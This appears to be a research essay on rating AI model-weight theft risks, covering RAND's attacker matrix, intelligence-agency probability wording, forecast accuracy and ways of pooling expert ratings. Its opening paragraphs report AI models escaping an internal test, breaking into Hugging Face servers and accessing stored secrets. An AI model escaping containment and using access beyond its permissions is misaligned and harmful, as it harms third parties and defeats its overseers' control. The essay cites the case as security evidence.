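OpenAI's models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

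No human team directed this attack, so a headcount would be close to zero. But the models had access to a leading developer's computers, which no amateur has, so the case doesn't show what an outsider could do with a public model. It is more worrying as an insider attack, because the models were already running inside the company that owned them. RAND's matrix has no column for that kind of attacker.

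The incident also shows that a recent case can be unreliable evidence. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). An analyst who added the case to a database during those ten days would probably have recorded the attacker as a human gang or a state.

Evidence about human attackers with AI tools comes from South Korea, where someone breached several of the largest banks within days in late September and early October 2026. The two House committees investigating the risks of Chinese models say, based on public reports, that the attacker used an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also say that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars of computing. That exceeds the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, but an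 OC2 operation could afford it. Once somebody publishes a stripped copy, others can use it without paying to strip the safeguards themselves.

RAND's definitions can accommodate some of this change because they describe operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a person or team of a given size. Under that wording, one person whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3. But then an attacker's budget and headcount no longer show which class the attacker belongs to, and a company can't assume that a lone attacker is weak.

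The single scale is a bigger problem. An AI model can help an amateur find software flaws but does much less for someone who has to get into a building or plant an employee. Of the 15 vectors in RAND's four categories of ordinary computer intrusion, amateurs score above 1 on eight and OC3 attackers do on 14. If AI tools gave amateurs OC3 skills in all 15, six more vectors would need defences at SL1. The real number is probably lower, because some OC3 ratings reflect an insider's access, which no software can supply.

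Rating digital skill separately from physical and human reach would solve part of this. Questions should also name the AI tools the attacker has, for example "an amateur with $1,000 and the best open model available in December 2026". Without a date, experts will imagine different tools, and readers won't know when the rating is out of date.

### Using cases without letting them set the ratings

Experts should rate an attack's feasibility before anyone mentions a past intrusion, for example on worksheets like those in RAND's 2026 study. They will still have in mind the cases they already know, so the analyst also needs to give them a better starting point.

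One option is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events that the analyst chooses before looking at any one of them. For deceptive messages, RAND cites a survey by the security company Barracuda in which one in five organisations had accounts compromised through targeted messages in 2021. If RAND's rating of 3 for amateurs is right and every organisation had faced one such operation that year, about half should have reported a compromise. The gap may mean that most organisations faced no such operation, that many never noticed a compromise, or that the rating is too high. Barracuda sells email security, so it had little reason to understate the problem. An expert who wants to keep the rating of 3 would have to say which explanation is right.

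Experts can easily misread a reference class. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 US data breaches, of which almost 12 percent had a physical element. Because the collection covers only known successes, this figure doesn't measure the chance that a physical attack will work. It is still useful for reminding a panel that has focused on Lapsus$ to consider physical attacks.

The cases a panel discusses should vary in fame, target and outcome. The second breach at Fireworks AI in October 2026 is far less famous than Stuxnet but much closer to weight theft. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals attacked a cloud provider hosting the company's research machines on 23 October, reached its development machines the next day, and obtained datasets and other AI-related data. A panel could discuss this breach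 alongside Stuxnet and at least one failed attempt. For each case, the analyst should record what access the attacker started with, what they obtained, how the case became public, and how many similar attempts are known. The last entry will usually be blank, which should make the panel more cautious.

Analysts can also ask experts which case, if any, they had in mind for each rating. If seven of the eight people who rated an attack name Stuxnet, their agreement is mostly evidence about Stuxnet, and the analyst should ask them to rate the attack again as if Stuxnet had never become public.

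## Intelligence agencies' standards for stating likelihood and dissent

Many of the people best placed to judge how feasible it is for a state to steal from an AI developer have worked for intelligence agencies. These agencies have argued since the 1950s about how to word uncertain judgments. US agencies now share rules for doing so, most of which an AI-security panel could copy. A 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how easily careful wording can be lost before it reaches readers.

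### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They called an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for CIA colleagues, Kent recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the planners had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members. Their odds ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

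Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They started with 11 phrases but cut the list to five because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7 percent, give or take about 5. The table had no phrase for chances between 12 and 20 percent, a range just below the most important threshold in RAND's matrix.

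Kent also wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. RAND's scale has no such entry, so every cell got a number. Kent recognized that analysts can rarely decline to give an estimate, because officials who need a figure for their plans threaten to ask somebody who knows less.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would overlook the definitions anyway. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* partly supports them. People mostly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but disagreed widely about other terms. This confusion can affect heads of government too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had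 "a fair chance of success". David Gray, who wrote their report, later said he had meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203 contains the rules that US agencies follow today. According to the National Intelligence University, it grew out of a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the failed estimate on Iraq. The current text is an amended version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts must be objective, independent of politics and timely, must use all available sources, and must meet nine "tradecraft" standards:

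1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what the reader needs to know.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.
8. Make accurate judgments, including difficult ones.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

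Analysts express likelihood using seven bands, each with two permitted terms. The table's last column adds the matching scores on RAND's scale.

| Permitted terms | Chance | RAND's score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | 1 |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | 1 |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | 2, or 3 above 40% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | 3 |
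| Likely; probable | 55–80% | 3, or 4 above 60% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | 5 |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | 5 |

The two scales share boundaries at 20 and 80 percent, so RAND could adopt the seven bands without moving the line that decides which defences a company needs. The seven bands would add finer distinctions at both ends of the scale. RAND's score of 1 merges "almost no chance" with "very unlikely", which are very different for a company that expects repeated attacks. Ten independent attempts with a 3 percent chance each have about a 26 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 80 percent if each has a 15 percent chance. The seven bands stop at 1 percent, so they don't cover attacks with a lower chance of success, such as an amateur trying to seize a company's premises by force.

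RAND's terms and those of intelligence agencies conflict in the middle of the probability range. RAND calls an attack with a 30 percent chance of success "likely feasible", while an intelligence analyst would call its success "unlikely". Both terms are defensible, but a security chief who hears "unlikely" may well decide not to defend against the attack. Kent also noted that calling a 30 percent chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound more negative than it should. Printing the percentage next to the term would help.

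Analysts who follow the directive also separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, which depends on factors such as how much evidence there is and how well they understand the subject. They are not allowed to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. RAND's table should make this distinction, because it gives the same scores to well-documented attacks and AI-specific ones. With a confidence column, the table would show "roughly even, high confidence" for an amateur trying to deceive an employee and "roughly even, low confidence" for a highly capable state trying distillation.

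Where appropriate, analysts should also name the developments that would change their uncertainty. For distillation, one such development might have been a rival's model suddenly matching the original on tasks the rival had never worked on.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Stating a probability clearly doesn't make it accurate. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know which way their analysts err.

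The best evidence on the accuracy of analysts' probabilities comes from the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Its 15 analysts put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts and left the numbers out of the finished reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011. Two specialists from outside the division determined the outcomes. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. Their probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. The best simple correction moved forecasts of 75 percent up to 90 and forecasts of 25 percent down to 10.

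Analysts were more cautious on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts hedge when a mistake would be serious, because they have to defend each forecast to their managers and to sceptical readers.

Vague wording limited how many forecasts Mandel and Barnes could test. They had to leave out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because it was unclear whether those forecasts had come true. Another 16 percent of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might".

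In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) think the questions may have been easy. Fifty-nine percent of the forecasts covered the next six months and 96 percent the next year, and the specialists rated the questions' difficulty after learning the outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers led a team that won a US government forecasting tournament, and its best groups scored about as well as the Canadians over similar periods. They also object that the usual scoring rule, which they use themselves, treats missing a disaster as no worse than a false alarm. This matters for the theft of model weights because a company can't get them back.

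In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes repeated the exercise on a larger collection of 2,013 forecasts, converting the verbal probabilities into numbers. They again found the forecasts well calibrated but too cautious, and found no evidence that easy topics explained the result.

Officials who answer quickly make the opposite mistake and are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. A random subset answered with terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" instead of numbers, and they were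 just as overconfident. The official terms may help readers understand a judgment, but they don't seem to improve it.

The two groups worked under different conditions, which probably explains much of the gap between the studies. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and answered to a manager, while the officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects. An expert who fills in a long feasibility worksheet works more like the officials, and one who defends a rating in a workshop somewhat more like the analysts.

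The difference could change which defences a company builds. If RAND's experts err as the surveyed officials did, an attack they put at 10 percent, a score of 1, succeeds about 32 percent of the time and should be scored 2. If they err as the Canadian analysts did, an attack they put at 25 percent, a score of 2, succeeds about 10 percent of the time and should be scored 1. The evidence on intelligence professionals therefore doesn't show whether to raise or lower the ratings near RAND's line.

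An analyst should find out whether a panel is overconfident or too cautious before trying to correct it. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, but warning everyone against overconfidence may make cautious people more cautious, according to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*.

### The aluminium tubes

On 1 October 2002 the US agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. One of the main disputes was about high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably were not.

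Energy still believed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. *Iraq* (2002), a mid-September technical note from its Office of Intelligence, based that view on signs other than the tubes. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) went further and found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. INR accepted the Energy specialists' judgment that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and added that the quantities, the way Iraq tested them and the lack of secrecy pointed to artillery rockets. Because INR relied partly on Energy's judgment, the two dissents on the tubes were only partly independent.

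The estimate's phrase "most agencies" was similarly misleading. Four agencies supported the centrifuge theory, but two of them, the NSA and the agency that handled satellite images, collect intelligence and don't weigh all the evidence. The agencies that do weigh all the evidence split two against two.

The CIA published the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), three days later, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force. The next table compares it with the classified key judgments, which the White House released in 2003. Those judgments appear in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

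| Question | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Were the tubes for centrifuges? | "Most agencies" said yes; Energy's dissent followed in brackets, and INR's stood at the end | "Most intelligence specialists" said yes, but "some" thought they were for conventional weapons |
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | "Most agencies" said yes; INR disagreed | "Most analysts" said yes |
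| Were the new drones mainly for biological or chemical attack? | Probably; Air Force intelligence disagreed | "Most analysts" said probably |
| How confident were the agencies? | A list of high, moderate and low confidence | No list |

Readers of the public paper could thus learn that somebody disagreed about the tubes, but not that the dissenters included the government's nuclear experts. The public paper also omitted much of the hedging. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings from which "we judge" or "we assess" was removed, which made opinions read as facts.

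The officials responsible told Senate staff that they had avoided "we" because they didn't know whether the paper would have a named author. They also said they never mentioned disputes between agencies in public documents, because doing so could show the country concerned which cover story was believable. An AI-security panel could create the same risk by explaining publicly why some members doubt that a foreign service has a particular capability.

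Even the classified text placed one dissent far from the claim it disputed. The estimate's passage on Iraq's alleged attempts to buy uranium in Africa was on page 24, while INR's opinion that the claims were "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about the tubes.

Reporting a dissent doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. According to Mother Jones, a summary written for President Bush stated that the State and Energy intelligence offices thought Iraq's aluminum tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. Three months later, Bush cited the tubes in the State of the Union address as evidence of a nuclear weapons effort.

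Better reporting of dissent would not have prevented the estimate's other major error. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and the released key judgments record no dissent on this point. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion, which is a reason to treat a unanimous 5 in the OC5 column with some suspicion.

### What an AI-security panel could borrow

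A panel could adopt several of the directive's standards unchanged, because they don't require classified information or an intelligence agency. It could use the seven likelihood bands, record confidence in a separate column, and list its assumptions, such as whether the company would notice an intrusion. It could consider alternative explanations. For example, a developer may have no recorded bribery attempts because nobody has tried, or because employees who took the money kept quiet. Following the rule about explaining changes would also have helped readers of RAND's 2026 study compare its findings with those from 2024.

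Significant disagreements should go next to the rating, with the dissenters' background and reasons. An entry might read, "Wiretaps by OC4: very unlikely, low confidence. The panel's three former intelligence officers judge success likely because they think companies overrate their encryption." The Iraq estimate is a reason to repeat the note wherever the rating appears, including in the summary and the press release.

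Some current assessments of AI security use similar words without defining them. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely" thwart gangs and insiders. Under the directive, that would mean thwarting 55 to 80 percent of their operations, and even at 80 percent, three independent attempts would leave about an even chance of a theft. RAND's phrase for SL5, "could plausibly be claimed", matches none of the directive's bands. When three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, they said it was "likely" done with Beijing's awareness. The NSA applies the directive to its intelligence assessments, but CISA, another of the three, isn't an intelligence agency, so the word may not have meant 55 to 80 percent.

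The standard on sources is harder for a public panel to apply. An intelligence analyst can describe a source's access and motives because colleagues with clearance can look up the underlying reports. Some experts on a public panel cannot give their reasons, so the panel can describe only how they came to know something, and its analyst usually has to take even that on trust. The panel also can't promise to use "all available" intelligence.

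Other parts of the directive depend on a permanent institution. Every agency must review its products against the standards, and must report on those reviews and train its analysts every year. An independent ombuds hears complaints from analysts who think somebody has distorted their work. A research group that assembles 30 experts once has no equivalent, but it could pay an outside reviewer to grade its draft against the nine standards and appoint someone outside the project to hear complaints from experts if the final table omits their dissent. Checking the panel's accuracy would take longer. The directive doesn't require agencies to count how often the events they call "likely" happen, so a panel that recorded its forecasts and checked them every year would be doing better than most agencies.

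## Combining divergent ratings into one table

An analyst has to combine a panel's answers into a rating before the report can print a dissent next to it. Suppose ten experts rate an attack on RAND's scale, and five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The average and the median are both 3, meaning that the attack is about as likely to work as not, which nobody on the panel believes. Converting the ratings to probabilities doesn't help, since five answers of 10 percent and five of 90 percent average to 50 percent. No single number can show that half the panel thinks the attack is very unlikely to work and the other half thinks it is very likely to work.

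### One panel, four answers

With a less even split, the choice of formula can determine whether a company needs a defence. Suppose eight experts rate an attack 1 and two rate it 4. The table uses the midpoints of RAND's bands, 10 percent for a 1 and 70 percent for a 4.

| Rule | What the analyst does | Result | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratings | Adds up the ratings and divides by ten | 1.6 | 2 |
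| Median | Takes the middle rating | 1 | 1 |
| Linear pool | Averages the probabilities | 22% | 2 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Averages the odds by multiplying them | 17% | 1 |

RAND requires a defence for any rating above 1, so two of these rules require one and two don't.

For the geometric mean, the analyst converts each probability to odds. A chance of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, and 70 percent is 7 to 3, or 2.33. The tenth root of the product of the ten odds is about 0.20, which converts back to a probability of 0.20/1.20, or 17 percent. This rule responds strongly to extreme answers. In a ten-person panel, an expert who lowers an estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the pooled odds by about a fifth, but lowers the linear pool by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

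The median doesn't reflect a minority's ratings until the minority becomes half the panel. If six experts say 1 and four say 4, the median is 1. It rises to 2.5 if one expert switches from 1 to 4, and to 4 if a second does. The mean has the opposite weakness, because one expert can change the rounded rating. If seven experts say 1 and an eighth says 5, the mean is 1.5, which rounds up to 2.

Performance weighting is a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who did better on seed questions. The panel's figure would rise from 22 to 30 percent if each of the two dissenters had twice as much weight as each of the other experts, and fall to 17 percent if each had half as much.

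Different aggregation rules often produce the same rating. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses the example of three hurricane models that give probabilities of 10, 25 and 70 percent. The linear pool is 35 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 31 percent and the median is 25 percent, all of which would be a 2 on RAND's scale. The choice of rule matters most when the estimates are far apart and the combined result is close to the boundary between two ratings.

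### Can anyone average a 1 and a 4?

Ratings from 1 to 5 are *ordinal*, meaning they rank items but don't necessarily show how far apart the items are. The step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2, in which case the average has no clear meaning.

Averaging severity ratings can greatly understate the expected loss. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used for AI risks, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million is a 3 ("substantial") and a loss of $100 billion or more is a 5 ("catastrophic"). If one expert expects a loss of $10 million and another expects $1 trillion, their ratings average 4 ("severe"), but their expected losses average about $500 billion, which is catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues rank risks by mean severity, and their top five score between 3.44 and 3.49. They warn that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

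This objection applies much less to RAND's scale because its bands are equally wide. The midpoint of rating *r* is 20*r* − 10 percent, so averaging the ratings is equivalent to averaging the midpoints. An average rating of 1.5, which rounds to 2, corresponds to exactly 20 percent.

But experts don't all mean the midpoint of a rating's range. The next table keeps the two dissenters at 70 percent and changes only the probability the other eight had in mind when they chose a 1.

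| What the eight meant by 1 | Mean rating | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 22% | 17% |
| 18% | 1.6 | 28% | 26% |

The published rating would be 2 in every row, although in the first row both ways of pooling the probabilities put the attack below the line. The median rating avoids the ordinal objection because it depends only on order, but it would be 1 in every row, including the last, where both pools are above the line. Asking the experts for probabilities would be better, and it would have taken them little extra effort because RAND had already defined its ratings as probabilities.

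### Which rule predicts best

Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where thousands of people predict political events and the organisers later score them. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used more than 1,300 experts' predictions of 69 geopolitical events. Its rule combines the forecasts on the scale of log-odds, as the geometric mean does, and then pushes the result towards 0 or 100 percent by an adjustable amount. The rule beat several widely used ones.

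That push, called extremizing, would be risky for a table of attacks. Raising the split panel's pooled odds to the power of 1.5 lowers the probability from 17 percent to 8 percent. This helps if ten people each hold a bit of evidence that the attack fails. If the two dissenters are the only ones who have seen the attack work, extremizing moves the estimate further from the truth.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined the first thirty forecasts on each question in tournament data and found that the median generally beat the mean, which outliers affect more. Keeping only the forecasters who had been most accurate in the previous season was among the most reliable ways to improve the combined forecast. Accuracy persisted, with a correlation of 0.70 between one season and the next.

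Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages work almost entirely by cancelling random errors. Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50 percent, because someone who misjudges a 3 percent chance can overestimate it by far more than they can underestimate it. In RAND's matrix this would push the estimates for some very unlikely attacks up towards the 20 percent line.

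Weighting experts by their past performance needs data that a panel on model-weight theft doesn't have. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from pairs of AI models, using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs to choose from, so some of these results may be luck, but the models in each group also had more than 1,000 questions in common. Security experts might answer ten or twenty seed questions. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, Calleo found that plain performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. Cooke's optimised version, which drops experts below a cut-off, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and did little or no better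 than equal weights.

None of this shows which rule is best for weight theft. The tournament forecasters mostly had access to the same news, and the 2022 analysis used only questions that were open for 180 days or less. But on a panel about state espionage, a few members know things that the others can't look up.

The right way to combine such a panel's ratings depends on what the numbers represent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each rule produces the correct probability from two reports. Averaging is correct if each report describes a different case and only one of the cases applies. Multiplying the odds is correct if the reports rest on independent evidence and started from even odds. The geometric mean is correct if both reports repeat the same evidence.

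In one simulation, a bettor bet repeatedly on the combined probability. When averaging was the correct rule, a bettor who used the geometric mean had about 13 percent less money after 100 rounds than one who averaged. When the evidence was independent, a bettor who averaged had about 1/478 as much as one who multiplied the odds, and a bettor who used the geometric mean had about 1/128 as much. The choice between the two means therefore matters much less than whether the experts have separate evidence.

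Whether to average probabilities or log odds is still disputed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers somebody who hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, gives 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2 percent. If one expert is right and the other wrong, the linear pool is correct, as Tammet and colleagues' first case implies.

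When two experts' probability estimates add up to more than 100 percent, averaging them, taking the geometric mean of the odds and multiplying the odds all give a combined probability above 50 percent. A company that defended only against attacks more likely to work than not would therefore make the same decision under all three methods. RAND's threshold is 20 percent, where the methods can lead to different decisions.

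### Four reasons for eight 1s and two 4s

**The experts have different information.** The two dissenters may have investigated real cases. Averaging treats their disagreement as noise and removes most of what they know. Averaging can also understate the evidence when experts agree. Suppose everyone would have given an attack 10 percent at first, and two experts each moved to 30 percent after studying separate cases. Their mean, median and geometric mean are all 30 percent. Tammet and colleagues' formula for independent evidence gives 62 percent, which is a 4 instead of a 2. If both experts had read the same report, 30 percent would be right.

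**The raters have read the question differently.** The dissenters may have pictured an insider and the others an outside gang. The cell should then be split in two, with a 4 in one and a 1 in the other. Saeri and colleagues had this problem when they asked who was responsible for risks to the welfare of AI systems. Some experts answered about harm to the systems and others about harm to people, so the team left the ratings out of its figures. It reported them only in supplementary material, with a warning not to read the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

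**They have different values.** Two people can agree that an attack has a 10 percent chance and disagree about whether to worry. In Tammet and colleagues' cost model, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A 20 percent threshold therefore suits a defence that costs a fifth of the loss it prevents. If a theft would cost a company $1 billion and a $50 million defence would reliably prevent it, the threshold should be 5 percent. An expert who knows this might rate the attack 2 to make sure the company acts. An analyst who picks the mean over the median because it is more cautious is doing something similar. It is better to estimate the probability as accurately as possible and then argue openly about where to set the threshold.

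Ratings may diverge because all ten experts have the same scanty evidence and are guessing. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record to anchor the estimates, and RAND's experts mostly agreed that the AI-specific attacks were uncertain. Pooling the ratings is reasonable in this case, but the range matters more than the central estimate, and each expert's own range matters as much as the gap between experts.

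The ratings alone can't show whether the experts disagree because of information, wording or values. An analyst could ask the two dissenters and a few of the majority, "What would you have to learn to give the other group's rating?" If an expert names a fact, the cause is probably information. The answer "It depends on who is attacking" suggests the cause is wording, and "It isn't worth the money" suggests it is values.

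### Consensus thresholds

Delphi organisers often decide in advance how much agreement counts as consensus. Under Saeri and colleagues' rule, the split panel has not reached consensus, because only 80 percent of its answers are within a point of the median and the rule requires 90 percent. If one of the two dissenters gives in, the panel has nine 1s and a 4, which meets the requirement.

A threshold for agreement therefore causes problems when the exercise can't end until it is met. The organiser then has a reason to press a lone dissenter, or to keep sending questionnaires until someone gives in from fatigue. Agreement reached this way adds no information about the attack. Saeri and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of rounds at three, and they report disagreement as a finding. They suggest that other methods might resolve it, such as adversarial collaboration, in which people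 on opposite sides work together on a way to settle their dispute.

Another solution is to end the rounds when the answers stop changing, however far apart they are. If the panel splits eight to two in two successive rounds, the exercise ends with disagreement as its result.

A threshold is still useful as a label. Since RAND's levels depend on the 20 percent line, an analyst could mark a cell "contested" whenever at least a fifth of the raters are on the other side of that line from the published rating. The split panel's cell would be marked whether the table showed a 1 or a 2. The cell for a panel with nine 1s and a 4 would not be, so this rule could still hide a lone insider. No rule based on counting raters can prevent that, so the analyst has to read the dissenter's reason.

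### What each cell should contain

A reader could reconstruct most of a dispute from five pieces of information. The table shows what each might look like for the split panel, and whether RAND published it in 2024.

| Item | Example | Published by RAND? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 10 | No |
| Spread | Eight 1s and two 4s | Only in words, mostly for whole categories |
| Split by background | Former intelligence officers: 1, 4, 4. Everyone else: 1 | No |
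| Strongest opposing reason | "I have investigated two cases in which this worked" | No |
| Change between rounds | Two experts moved from 4 to 1 after the workshop | No |

The split by background matters most here. Readers who saw only the eight 1s and two 4s would probably side with the majority, but they might not if they knew that two of the three raters with intelligence experience gave the 4s. The phrase "most agencies" misled readers of the 2002 Iraq estimate in the same way, because it didn't convey the dissenters' expertise.

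The table should include the opposing reason so that readers can judge it, not to justify giving its author more weight. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used a language model to score 55,463 written explanations for signs of good and bad reasoning. A single explanation's score had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of the forecast it explained. The correlation was 0.51 when scores were averaged over many explanations by the same person, but a panellist who rates a few attacks won't write that many.

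RAND's "center of mass" does poorly against this list. When ratings diverge, it can be a score that no expert gave. RAND warned that a score doesn't imply agreement, but it could also have published a count of the answers, including the remarks and ranges that were hard to average.

Saeri and colleagues use a 10 percent reference line but still let readers see how close each result is to it. Assuming that governments and companies take practical precautions, their panel gave each of five risks an 11 or 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and gave AI misalignment 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of the scale could move a risk across the line. RAND's ratings are rounded, so readers can't see which ones were close to a cutoff.

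### Simplicity and anonymity

RAND's one-digit table should stay at the front of the study because people use it for its simplicity. Five items for each of 190 cells would make 950 entries, and a head of security who has to choose defences this year won't read them. All the entries could still go in a spreadsheet, with a mark in the main table on each contested cell. An analyst short of time could start with the 66 cells around the 20 percent boundary.

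Protecting the raters' anonymity is harder. RAND thanked 18 of its experts by name, and others chose not to be named. If a row has eight raters, three of them former intelligence officers, a reader with that list might guess who gave the 4s. A written reason for a rating, such as "I have investigated two cases", could identify the expert to a former employer, and experts who expect that may give blander ratings or decline to take part. Saeri and colleagues could publish their data more safely because at least 34 people rated each risk.

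The five items differ in how much they could reveal about individual raters. An analyst can leave out the split by background wherever a group has fewer than about four members, and can paraphrase the opposing reason and let the expert who gave it approve the wording. Changes between rounds can safely be reported as totals. The number of raters and the spread reveal almost nothing about any one person unless the panel is unanimous, so RAND could have printed those two for nearly every cell.
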